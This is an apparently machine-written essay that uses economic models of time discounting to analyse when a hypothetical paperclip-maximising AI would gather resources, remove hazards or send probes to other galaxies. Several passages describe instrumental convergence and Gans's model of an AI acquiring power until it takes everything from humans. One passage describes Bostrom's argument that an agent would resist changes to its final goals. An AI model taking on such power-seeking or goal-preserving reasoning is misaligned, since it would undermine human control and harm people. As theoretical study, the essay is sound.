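# Time discounting and resource acquisition in utility-maximising agents

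## What the agent maximises and how time enters

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it arrives. Resource acquisition means gathering matter, energy, computing power, money or space for later use. Discounting bears on resource acquisition whenever an agent can either have a little of what it wants now or first build up its resources and have much more later. Economists call such decisions, like a farmer's decision to hold back seed corn, intertemporal choices. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, define these as choices involving tradeoffs among costs and benefits at different times. Most of the theory was developed for people and nations deciding how much to save, but it applies just as well to an imagined agent with one goal and no natural lifespan, where the effects of patience are easier to see.

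### The paperclip maximiser

The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* entry traces the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, around 2003. The goal is deliberately pointless, to avoid debate about whether it is a good one.

The agent has a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Since it rarely knows what an act will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the act with the highest total. If one act yields 100 paperclips for certain and another gives an even chance of 300 or none, the agent takes the second, which has an expected yield of 150. It can be wrong about the consequences. The definition on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI,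 requires only that it always prefer the action it expects to lead to more paperclips.

An outcome here is a whole history of the world, from first moment to last. The agent ranks histories by the paperclips in them, and dates matter to it only if that ranking depends on them. Most discussions word the goal too loosely to settle whether it does. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent whose goal is to "manufacture as many paperclips as possible", which suggests counting every clip ever made. An older wiki entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, has the agent accumulating paperclips, which suggests counting the stock of clips at a given time. The more exact definition on LessWrong multiplies the number of clips by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe.

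Suppose the world lasts 100 years and the agent has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Clips ever made | Clips existing at the end | Clip-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make 2,000 flimsy clips that fall apart after a year | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Make 500 durable clips at the start | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Build machines for 90 years, then make 900 durable clips | 900 | 900 | 9,000 |

The best plan depends on how the agent counts paperclips. An agent that counts every clip ever made can wait ninety years at no loss, and it could even gain by melting down finished clips and making new ones from the same metal. An agent that counts only the final stock benefits, if anything, from making clips late, because clips made early have longer to rust.

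An agent that counts clip-years loses value by waiting, because every year of delay removes a year of existence from every clip it could already have had. The agent is perfectly patient despite this loss, since a clip's existence in the last year counts exactly as much as its existence in the first. The proportion of value lost shrinks as the future gets longer. Delaying a batch of durable clips by one year loses 1 per cent of their value in a world that lasts a century, and a billionth in a world that lasts a billion years.

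In the third plan, the agent spends ninety years on machines it does not want for their own sake. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that AI systems of almost any design, once sufficiently advanced, would tend to acquire resources in this way unless something explicitly counteracted the tendency, because most goals take matter, energy and computation, and having more of these usually allows a better result. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that such systems will want resources sooner rather than later, so that they can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He counts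 resource acquisition among these goals but notes exceptions. Acquiring more may not be worth the investment for an agent that cannot expand easily, a latecomer may find that competitors already hold everything, and a very high discount rate can discourage investment in new technology. The thesis therefore establishes that resources are useful, but not how long a given agent would wait for them.

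### The discounted sum

An agent can also care about dates directly. The standard way to represent this cuts time into steps, gives each step its own utility u, and adds the utilities up with shrinking weights:

V = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

V is the value of the whole history as judged from now. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher γ means a more patient agent. At γ = 1 every weight equals 1, so V is a plain sum. In continuous time the weight on a benefit t years away is e^(−rt), where the discount rate r is the proportional rate at which the weight falls. This is called exponential discounting because the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year.

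A yearly factor of 0.95 corresponds to a rate of about 5.1 per cent. Over ten years the discounting is fairly mild, since a unit of utility a decade away still counts for 0.60. A unit a century away counts for 0.0059, so one unit now equals nearly 169 units then. An agent with this factor values an endless stream of one unit per year at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units, and more than 99 per cent of that value comes from the first hundred years. The result is very sensitive to γ. With a factor of 0.99, one unit now equals only 2.7 units in a century, and with 0.90 it equals about 37,600.

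The formula goes back to a 1937 paper by the American economist Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson was trying to measure how much more satisfaction, or utility, a person gets from one income than from another, not just which they prefer. He imagined giving someone a sum of money to spend over a period, with interest on whatever they had not yet spent, and working out the shape of their utility function from their pattern of spending. That required a rule for comparing satisfaction at different dates, and he chose a constant discount rate for simplicity.

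Samuelson also had to assume that satisfaction at each moment depends only on consumption at that moment. This excludes some ordinary cases. In Fievet's example, how much a diner values the first dish may depend on whether there is a second. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that a person maximises a discounted sum of these satisfactions. But he noticed its most convenient property, which is that someone who discounts at a constant rate and reconsiders the plan halfway through will choose to carry on with it. Such preferences are time-consistent, whereas an agent that discounts along another curve may later want to change its plan.

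### What looks like impatience

Pure time preference is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Much behaviour that looks like pure time preference has some other cause, and an agent that doesn't discount the future (γ = 1) would behave the same way.

Suppose that each year brings a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that permanently closes an agent's factory. The chance that the factory is still running after t years is 0.95^t, so the agent weights output in year t as it would with a discount factor of 0.95 and no hazard. An observer could not tell from its choices between sooner and later output whether it faces a hazard or has a pure time preference. Unlike pure time preference, though, a hazard gives the agent a reason to pay for guards or a second factory, because a lower hazard rate makes the later years worth more to it.

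The effect of a hazard also depends on what it threatens. Finished clips may well survive the loss of the factory, in which case the hazard reduces only the value of clips not yet made. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), which asks how much of its income a nation should save, names future wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor its theory neglects. Ramsey warned that assuming a very low rate of interest would not adequately allow for them, since they destroy the capital along with the interest.

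Opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, applies to resources but not to finished paperclips, which the agent cannot reinvest. If the agent's steel works grow by 10 per cent a year when it reinvests, 100 tonnes of steel today become 110 tonnes next year, so it should refuse to exchange 100 tonnes now for 105 next year, however patient it is. But if it counts clips ever made, it will not care which year it receives finished paperclips. Ramsey made the same distinction for money. A person who can borrow and lend at interest must be equally pleased with £1 now and £1 plus a year's interest in a year's time, because they can swap one for the other, but their rate of discount for enjoyment may be quite different.

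Someone may also take a dollar today over $1.10 next year because they doubt that the $1.10 will ever arrive. This doubt need not grow with the delay. If one in ten people who promise a payment is a cheat, the promised payment loses a tenth of its expected value whether it is due in one year or in twenty. A constant hazard or a discount factor would reduce its value further with each year of delay.

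### The dispute over pure time preference

With those causes set aside, Ramsey saw no good reason to care less about a benefit just because it comes later. He called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. His subject was a nation, so many of the later enjoyments belong to other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, his government maximises the expected sum of well-being over everyone now alive and everyone who will ever be born. A toothache in 2090 hurts as much as one this year, and it is hard to see why its date would make it matter less. The economist Arthur Pigou had already written of "our irrational discounting" in 1920, in a passage quoted on the HET Website, which covers the history of economic thought. Pigou reported wide agreement that the state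 should give the future some protection against this discounting.

Compounding makes the objection clearer. With a yearly factor of 0.95, preventing one death today is worth allowing 168 deaths a century from now. Applied to the past, the same factor implies that one person alive four hundred years ago outweighs about 800 million people living today, which hardly anyone believes. A defender can answer that nobody can act on the past, so a preference about it has no practical effect. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the weight should fall in only one direction.

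Economists have a different reply, based on what people do. People who borrow at 5 per cent give up $1.05 next year for $1 today, and the choice affects their own money and lives. They argue that a theorist who calls this preference a mistake overrules the people whose welfare the theory is meant to serve.

This has some force as an argument for respecting people's choices, but it is weaker as evidence of pure time preference. A borrower may expect to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less. Ramsey also argued that the market interest rate depends mainly on how productive capital is, so it can far exceed the reward people need for waiting.

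The discount factor also depends on how utility is related to money. Suppose a person is indifferent between £100 now and £110 in a year. If utility is proportional to money, the discount factor is 100/110, or 0.91. If utility is proportional to the square root of money, the same indifference implies 0.95, and if it is proportional to the square, 0.83. In general, raising both the utility function and the discount factor to the same power leaves every choice between single dated payments unchanged. Fievet cites the theorem behind this, which Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, and concludes that without more detail the discount rate alone cannot express a preference for the present. Samuelson had suggested measuring the discount rate by finding the interest rate at which a person spreads spending evenly over time. At that rate the reward for waiting cancels the impatience,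 so the interest rate equals the discount rate. But the test works only if people maximise the kind of sum that he thought arbitrary, and the rate it finds would still include any hazard the person has in mind.

Whether discounting is defensible does not settle how an artificial agent would behave. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. Similarly, if Ramsey was right, a paperclip maximiser with γ = 0.95 has an indefensible goal, but it may still pursue that goal with great skill.

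Another argument for discounting applies when the future has no end. If every year counts equally, a stream of one unit a year and a stream of two units a year both add up to infinity, so their sums cannot rank them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans started with preferences over whole streams and derived the discount factor from them instead of assuming it (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*). Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) report his further argument that no satisfactory ordering of a wide enough range of infinite streams treats everyone's welfare equally. Kenneth Arrow accepted the argument's logic, in their words "perhaps rather reluctantly".

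Ramsey avoided the problem by assuming that enjoyment has a finite maximum rate, which he named Bliss. He added up how far each moment falls short of Bliss, and that total can be finite even when total enjoyment is not. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips has no such maximum, and it may face a choice in which no plan is best.

### Endless paperclips, limited utility

Utility can have an upper limit even though the number of paperclips, in principle, has none. For example, an agent's utility could be n/(n + 1,000,000), where n is the number of paperclips. A million paperclips give a utility of 0.5, nine million give 0.9 and 99 million give 0.99. Each extra paperclip raises utility, but it never reaches 1.

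When outcomes are certain, this agent makes the same choices as one with utility n, since both prefer more clips to fewer. They differ in which gambles they accept. Suppose each holds a million clips and can stake them all on a fair coin toss. The agent with unbounded utility accepts if the prize is above two million clips. The bounded agent refuses whatever the prize, because the prize's utility is below 1, so the toss has an expected utility below the 0.5 it already has. Waiting under a hazard is a gamble of this kind, in which the agent stakes the clips available now.

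A ceiling on utility does not remove the motive to gather resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to keep checking the count, without end if checking had no relevant downside.

Ramsey's savers also have a ceiling on utility, which he called Bliss, and without discounting they save a very large share of their income. His rule is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption (the utility of one more pound spent), should equal Bliss minus present enjoyment. He illustrated it with a family earning £500 a year, with Bliss set at 8. Spending £200 gives the family a utility of 3, and another pound would add about 1/60. Saving the other £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5 = 8 − 3. Ramsey admitted that saving three fifths of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest. If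 the family discounts future utility at a higher rate than its savings earn interest, it runs down its capital until it lives at subsistence level.

Whether an agent should gather resources first and make paperclips later depends on how fast its resources grow compared with how fast the weight on later paperclips falls. Whether there is a best time to stop waiting may depend on whether the agent has a final date to plan around. In Ramsey's model, a person with a long but fixed lifespan saves at first and spends the savings later, while a community that lasts for ever has no final date. The t in the discounted sum is also ambiguous, since it could measure calendar time or the agent's own processing time. Bostrom lists running a mind faster among the uses of extra computing power, and a mind that runs a thousand times faster goes through a thousand years of its own processing in one calendar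 year.

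## A factory that can build machines or paperclips

Suppose a paperclip maximiser owns a factory that can make either paperclips or more machines for the factory. Let K be the factory's stock of resources. While the agent reinvests all the factory's output, K grows at rate g, so K(t) = K₀e^(gt), where K₀ is the initial stock. Once the agent switches to making paperclips, K stays constant and the factory makes K clips a year. The agent counts every clip ever made and values machines only for the clips they will make.

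### A fixed final date

Take first an agent that does not discount and knows that everything ends at date T. If it switches to paperclips at time s, it has K₀e^(gs) of resources and T − s years in which to use them, so it ends with

N(s) = K₀e^(gs)(T − s)

paperclips. Waiting longer makes the factory bigger but leaves less time to use it. The derivative of N is K₀e^(gs)[g(T − s) − 1], which is positive until T − s = 1/g and negative afterwards. The best switching time is therefore T − 1/g.

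If the agent forgoes one clip at time t, it gains g units of capacity, which make g(T − t) clips by the end. At 10 per cent growth with fifty years left, forgoing one clip yields at least five. With ten years left it yields exactly one, and after that the agent should make the clip.

With g = 10 per cent a year and T = 1,000 years, the factory builds machines for 990 years and then makes paperclips for ten. If it could make one clip a year at the start, it ends with about 10⁴⁴ clips, compared with 1,000 if it had made clips from the beginning. Switching a year early or late loses only about half of 1 per cent of the clips, but switching ten years early loses 26 per cent. If the world lasted a million years, the agent would still make clips only in the last ten, and if it lasted less than ten years, the agent would start straight away.

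Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, solves this problem for a firm that sells its output at a fixed price, with growth at a rate of 1. Although the firm may reinvest any fraction of its output, it does best to reinvest everything until time T − 1 and then sell everything, or to sell everything from the start if T is 1 or less. The value of an extra unit of capacity and the value of a unit sold don't depend on how much the firm is reinvesting at that moment, so all the output should go to whichever use is worth more. Calogero calls a plan that jumps between extremes like this "bang-bang".

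The factory in this model can switch from building machines to making paperclips immediately, which is not very realistic. In another of Calogero's models, one sector makes investment goods and another makes consumer goods, and the planner must divide new capacity between them. The planner has to stop expanding the first sector earlier, at T − 2/g, because the second needs time to build up. At 10 per cent growth, that is twenty years before the end. The original factory would also switch at T − 2/g if its owner counted clip-years, because a clip made late has little time left to exist.

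### No final date

Without a final date, an agent that discounts at rate r and switches at time s receives K(s) clips a year from then on. The discounted value of that stream is

V(s) = K(s)e^(−rs)/r = K₀e^((g − r)s)/r.

If g is below r, V falls as s rises, so the agent produces at once. If g is above r, V rises without limit, so the agent always gains by waiting longer and no switching time is best. With growth of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent, starting now is worth 20 clips for each unit of resources, starting in ten years is worth 33, and starting in a century is worth nearly 3,000. If the discount rate is 12 per cent instead, starting now is worth 8.3 clips and starting in ten years is worth 6.8.

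With a final date T, there is again a best time to switch from building machines to making paperclips, but the agent is not much less extreme. One unit of capacity at time t is then worth (1 − e^(−r(T − t)))/r, and the agent keeps reinvesting while g times this value exceeds 1. With g = 10 per cent and T = 1,000 years, the results are as follows.

| Discount rate | Years without paperclips | Years of production |
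| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 990 | 10 |
| 5% | 986.1 | 13.9 |
| 9% | 974.4 | 25.6 |
| 9.9% | 953.5 | 46.5 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 1,000 |

An agent can be quite impatient and still wait for most of a millennium, which I would not have guessed from the formula for a final date alone.

 The discount rate makes little difference until it comes very close to the growth rate, and then it changes everything.

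A constant hazard h that closes the factory but spares finished clips acts like extra discounting. Multiplying the chance of survival, e^(−ht), by the discount weight e^(−rt) gives e^(−(r + h)t), so the hazard simply adds to the discount rate:

V(s) = K₀e^((g − r − h)s)/(r + h).

An agent with no pure time preference will therefore produce at once if its factory grows by 10 per cent a year and faces an annual hazard of 12 per cent. The sum r + h assumes the same hazard during gathering and production. If the hazards differ, only the one during gathering determines whether waiting is worthwhile, because the hazard during production lowers the value of production by the same proportion whenever production starts.

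### When growth slows down

Constant growth for 990 years is physically absurd. If a paperclip weighs a gram, 10⁴⁴ of them weigh as much as fifty billion Suns. Suppose instead that resources grow as K = t³, as they might for an agent spreading through space at a steady speed. Switching at time s is then worth

V(s) = s³e^(−(r + h)s)/(r + h),

which is greatest at s = 3/(r + h). The proportional growth rate of t³ is 3/t, so it starts high and keeps falling, and the agent stops gathering when it has fallen to r + h. If r + h is 5 per cent a year, that takes 60 years. At 0.1 per cent it takes 3,000 years, and an agent that stopped after 1,000 would get only 27 per cent of the best value.

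The wait is now finite for any r + h above zero, however small. The calculation assumes that gathering uses all of the agent's resources. An agent that can gather with only a small share of them need not stop gathering when it starts making paperclips.

An example from an online debate about discounting has the same structure. A man plans to play go in a coffee shop for ever, gaining one unit of utility for each win and losing one for each defeat. He can play slowly, with one game an hour and a 70 per cent chance of winning, or quickly, with three games an hour and a 60 per cent chance. Quick play earns him an average of 0.6 units an hour and slow play earns 0.4, so he plays quickly. The local professional then offers him lessons. Each lesson lowers his utility by 50 units, keeps him away from the coffee shop for a week, and turns 1 per cent of his losses into wins.

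If he plays fifty hours a week, he earns 30 units a week. He gives up 80 units in all for the first lesson, which then adds 1.2 units a week, so he recovers the 80 in 67 weeks. Later lessons help less, since he has fewer losses left to turn into wins, and he gives up more for them in missed play. But their benefit lasts for ever, so without discounting he eventually recovers what he gave up for each one, and he keeps taking lessons and never plays another game.

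With a weekly discount factor of 0.999, or about 0.95 a year, the player's best plan is to take 188 weeks of lessons, after which he wins about 94 per cent of his games. With a weekly factor below about 0.985, he takes no lessons. Any discounting eventually brings him back to the coffee shop to play, because his win rate can't rise above 100 per cent. The factory with constant growth has no such limit, so it switches to making paperclips only if the discount rate is at least g.

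The problem also disappears if lessons wear off. In a variant of the example, the player has a small stroke every six months that turns 5 per cent of his wins into losses, and a yearly insight that turns 10 per cent of his losses into wins. The advantage from a lesson then shrinks by about 19 per cent a year. The first lesson brings in about 300 units in total instead of an unlimited amount, and eventually even a player who does not discount gains more by playing than by studying.

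### The turnpike

Growth economists found a similar pattern in plans for whole economies and named it after the turnpike, an American toll road. A driver on a long journey can save time by detouring to a fast road, staying on it for most of the distance and leaving it near the destination. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the idea to a memorandum that Samuelson wrote in 1949. In its classical form, the plan covers a long but finite period, with given stocks at the start and the end. The best plan stays close to the path of fastest balanced growth for most of that period, even though that path does not depend on the final date.

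The paperclip factory is an extreme case of turnpike behaviour. It reinvests all its output in new machines until 1/g years before the end, however long the whole period is.

The turnpike is quite different with diminishing returns. Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, considers a planner who maximises discounted consumption per worker in an economy where each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. As in the factory, the planner first invests everything. This stops being worthwhile when capital reaches a level k*, where one more unit adds just enough output to cover the discount rate, the wear on capital and the growth of the workforce. From then on the planner invests only enough to hold capital at k* and consumes the rest. Shell proves that as the planning period gets longer, the fraction of time spent away from k* approaches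 zero.

Suppose that output per worker is the square root of capital per worker, that wear and population growth together reduce capital per worker by 5 per cent a year, and that the economy starts with one unit of capital per worker. A planner with a discount rate of 5 per cent invests everything for about nine and a half years, until capital reaches 25, and then consumes 3.75 units a year. A planner who does not discount invests everything for nearly 26 years, until capital reaches 100, and then consumes 5 units a year. Economists call the higher capital level the golden rule, because it allows the highest sustainable consumption. The lower level is the modified golden rule, which accounts for discounting. *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* (Cass, 1966) established a similar turnpike result for a society that plans its consumption over a finite period.

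A perfectly patient agent therefore waits 26 years in this economy and 990 in the factory. The longer wait depends on assuming that the millionth machine adds as much as the first.

The models also differ in what must be left at the final date. Shell requires the planner to leave a minimum amount of capital, because people will live on after that date. Khan and Piazza study a forester who must hand on the forest in a given state. They show that, under certain conditions, a long plan still keeps the forest close to the state with the greatest sustained yield of timber for most of the time. The paperclip maximiser has nobody to provide for after T, so it can leave its machines worthless.

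The abrupt switch also depends on each paperclip being worth the same however many others the agent makes that year. Ramsey's savers get less from each extra pound they spend in a given year, so they spread their spending across all the years. A ceiling on the utility of the total number of paperclips does not make an agent spread out its production in this way. If there is no hazard, the agent still wants the largest total, so it still switches at T − 1/g.

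### Paying to remove a hazard

Suppose the agent no longer has to accept the hazard and can use resources to remove it, perhaps by repairing a boiler that might explode. The factory yields one unit at every step, starting now, and has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down for good between one step and the next. Without the hazard, the stream is worth 1/(1 − γ). With it, the expected value of each step's output is 0.99γ times that of the step before, so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.99γ). The agent would give up at most the difference between these two values for the repair.

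For γ = 0.99, the stream is worth 100 units without the hazard and 50.25 with it, so the agent would give up as much as 49.75 units to remove the hazard. For γ = 0.9, the values are 10 and 9.17, so it would give up as much as about 0.83. The patient agent would permanently give up almost half of its output to remove a 1 per cent hazard, and the impatient agent would give up about 8 per cent.

If the agent must shut the factory to remove the hazard, and the factory is safe while it is shut, the patient agent would accept up to 68 steps without output, while the impatient agent would not accept even one. An agent with γ = 1 and no final date would accept a shutdown of any finite length, because the stream of output is worth 100 units with the hazard and its value has no limit without it.

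Removing a hazard can also lead the agent to delay making paperclips. If g is 10 per cent, r is 5 per cent and h is 6 per cent, the agent makes paperclips at once. Without the hazard, growth exceeds the discount rate, so the agent builds machines first.

### Costs other than delay

Better technology usually takes resources as well as time. Bostrom lists the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with what the agent already has. He says a very high discount rate discourages investment, but how high it must be depends on how quickly the investment returns what the agent put in. If an improvement uses up 30 clips now and yields one extra clip a year for ever, the extra clips are worth 100 clips now at a discount rate of 1 per cent but only 20 at 5 per cent, so an agent with the higher rate should refuse it. If the same improvement yielded ten clips a year, the agent would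 accept it at any rate up to 33 per cent.

Bostrom also says an agent may hold back from a technology that could threaten its own stability. In the factory model, such a technology raises both the growth rate g and the hazard rate h. If it raises g by 3 percentage points and h by 5, waiting becomes less attractive, even though the factory grows faster while it survives.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2018) models a case where the danger comes from the agent's own helper. The model has no dates or discounting. It describes a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power but can use resources to gain it, and higher levels of power require more resources. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than every human and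 takes everything. If the resources required rise fast enough, it stops earlier.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has the same problem with this specialist that its makers had with it. The specialist would want something other than paperclips, would want more resources than the paperclip AI could spare, and would be strong enough to take them. It would spend everything on gaining more power and leave the paperclip AI with no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. The paperclip AI does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that such an AI would obtain resources only through voluntary trade, which could not leave humans worse off.

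This result holds only if the loss of control is nearly certain. Suppose the specialist would multiply the paperclip AI's resources by 100, but had only a 5 per cent chance of handing them over and would otherwise keep everything. The expected number of paperclips is then five times what it would be without the specialist, so an agent with unbounded utility should take the risk. An agent with the utility function n/(n + 1,000,000) and enough resources for a million clips should refuse, because the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.05, while refusing gives 0.5.

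The paperclip AI might also design the specialist to want paperclips, or to want to hand over its gains. Gans considers the second design and argues that the specialist could never be sure its job was finished. It might keep gathering power in case it was still needed, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for clips. The two AIs would then have a conflict of interest, but the paperclip AI would not necessarily lose everything. The paperclip AI's goal may also be much easier to copy into another machine than human values are.

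Gans acknowledges that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent and keep its original goal while doing so. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since it will do more for its present goals later if it still has them. Gans leaves it to AI researchers and philosophers to determine whether an AI could keep its goal through a thorough redesign of itself. If it could, gaining power would again be an ordinary investment, and the AI would take everything whenever each increase in power brought in more resources than it used.

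## Distant galaxies and a colder universe

In a note to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that an agent with a constant discount rate would still have reason to seek new territory in the very distant future. Because nothing travels faster than light, the resources of an agent that spreads through space can grow no faster than t³, while discounting shrinks the weight on them exponentially. Resources obtained in the very distant future are therefore worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources it would spend at that time to obtain them. If it launches a probe 100 million years from now, using resources it acquired shortly before, it discounts the resources it uses and the yield by the same factor.

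### When a probe is worth sending

Suppose the agent launches a probe at time t at a cost of c, and the probe yields b after a delay of L years. Judged from today, the cost is ce^(−rt) and the yield is be^(−r(t + L)). The factor e^(−rt) appears in both, so the launch date drops out, and the probe is worth sending if

be^(−rL) > c, which means r < ln(b/c)/L.

Bostrom allows for the leftover factor e^(−rL) by saying that cost and yield shrink alike "modulo a constant factor". This factor matters little between neighbouring stars. On a 50-year trip, an agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent needs a yield of about 12 times the cost, which should be easy for a self-copying probe that takes over a whole planetary system. For a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, the same agent would need a ratio of yield to cost with more than 54,000 digits, while the number of atoms in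 the observable universe has about 80 digits.

The table gives the highest yearly discount rate at which a probe is worth sending. On the three longer trips, the probe travels at close to the speed of light.

| Trip | Delay in years | Yield of 10⁶ times the cost | Yield of 10³⁰ times the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A neighbouring star, at a tenth of light speed | 50 | 28% | 138% |
| Across the Milky Way without stopping | 100,000 | 0.014% | 0.069% |
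| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 0.00055% | 0.0028% |
| The Virgo cluster of galaxies | 50 million | 0.000028% | 0.00014% |

The highest acceptable discount rate depends far more on distance than on yield. A trip ten times as long cuts the rate to a tenth, whereas multiplying the yield by 10²⁴ raises it only fivefold, because the yield enters through its logarithm.

An agent with a discount rate of 5 per cent could still settle the whole Milky Way by moving from each star to the next. Today it would place almost no value on reaching a star 100,000 light-years away, but once its frontier is close to that star, the last trip will be worth making. Because exponential discounting is time-consistent, the agent has no reason to forbid that trip in advance. This works only if it launches probes from the frontier. If every probe had to leave from the home planet, L would grow with distance, and the agent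 would refuse trips of more than about 1,400 years even if they yielded 10³⁰ times the resources spent.

The agent's expansion stops at the first gap that is too wide for its discount rate. Bostrom expects growth to come in spurts, as colonisation reaches nearby planets, then nearby stars, then other galaxies and superclusters, with wider gaps at each stage. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, suggests that slow ships could shorten the gaps between galaxies by using the stars that drift there as way points. If the longest gap on the way to Andromeda were 50,000 light-years, an agent expecting to gain 10³⁰ times the resources it uses could have a discount rate of up to 0.14 per cent. That is fifty times the limit for a direct flight, though still well below the rates economists usually discuss.

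### Growing and producing at the same time

A factory owner with a 5 per cent discount rate and resources that grow as t³ stops gathering them and starts making paperclips after 60 years. Yet the argument about probes implies that the same agent would keep sending them to nearby stars as long as any were left to reach. These conclusions are compatible because the agent gives up much less to keep growing in the second case.

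The factory owner must leave everything it owns unproductive in order to keep growing. After 1,000 years its resources grow by only 0.3 per cent a year, far too little to justify delaying all production by a year. A probe uses only a tiny part of those resources, and the rest can make paperclips in the meantime. The number of probes needed each year and the territory they add both grow with the surface of the agent's territory, as t². The yield per probe therefore stays the same, even though the territory grows by an ever smaller percentage.

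So the agent makes no paperclips for up to 60 years, then makes them nearly everywhere while its frontier keeps moving outwards. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a similar policy for civilisations that want to compute, which could keep most of their activity in efficient local sites and still send probes, which need few resources, to nearby stars.

### Galaxies that drift out of reach

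An agent that does not discount will send a probe across any distance if the probe gains more resources than it uses. It still has a reason to hurry, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group together, but the space between this group and the others is stretching, and in the long run the distances between groups will double every 12 billion years. According to Ord, a signal sent today at the speed of light can reach only the roughly 20 billion galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. About three more galaxies move permanently out of reach every year.

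Three galaxies a year is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but it is only one part in 5 billion of what the agent could reach. A delay of a million years loses 0.02 per cent of the galaxies, 100 million years loses 2 per cent, and a billion years loses about 20 per cent. After 150 billion years only the Local Group is left. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch, or the value of what the agent does in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion. A speed increase of one part in 15 billion is also enough, because the volume that ships can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed.

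These figures are based on the assumption that the energy driving the acceleration has a constant density, as in the standard cosmological model. Ord notes that measurements fit this assumption to within about 10 per cent but do not prove it. If the acceleration stopped, the present limit on reachable galaxies would no longer hold, and this reason for hurrying could disappear.

The case for haste looks stronger if the agent cares about what happens in each galaxy in the meantime. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many human lives would be lost by delaying colonisation of the Virgo Supercluster. He assumes that it has 10¹³ stars, that each can power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating one human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ people at a time, so a century's delay would lose about 10³⁸ lives,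 or 10²⁹ a second. With biological people instead, at ten billion per star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying colonisation by 10 million years would lose only a small fraction of the total welfare. Reducing the risk of never colonising by one percentage point would be worth a longer delay than that. He adds that "some degree of time-discounting" would not change the conclusion, but he does not say how much.

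Suppose that a precaution raises the chance of successful colonisation from 99 to 100 per cent. An agent that discounts at rate r would accept a delay of up to about 0.01/r years for it, which is one year at a rate of 1 per cent and ten years at 0.1 per cent. It would accept a delay of 10 million years only if its rate were no more than about one part in a billion a year. By Bostrom's account, the delays that people can realistically affect last years or decades, so even at a rate of 0.1 per cent the agent would have to weigh speed seriously against safety.

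A paperclip maximiser that counts every clip ever made loses nothing while a galaxy goes unused, as long as the materials are still there when it arrives. Stars burn fuel in the meantime, but Ord points out that they radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. That loss would be minor for an agent that could convert a reasonable fraction of ordinary matter into energy.

### Ships that overtake earlier ships

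Better engines give the agent a reason to hold back. If ships keep getting faster, one that leaves later may arrive first. Suppose that a trip would take τ₀ years at today's speed and that speed grows at rate g. A ship that leaves s years from now arrives after

s + τ₀e^(−gs)

years in total. This is smallest when the trip itself takes 1/g years. As long as the trip would take longer than that, waiting another year shortens it by more than a year.

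Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, calls this the wait calculation. It finds the one departure date that is better than any earlier or later date, and so offers a way out of what he calls an incentive trap, in which nobody leaves because everybody expects a later ship to overtake them. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his figures for a journey of six light-years, roughly the distance to Barnard's Star. With growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the trip then takes 145 years.

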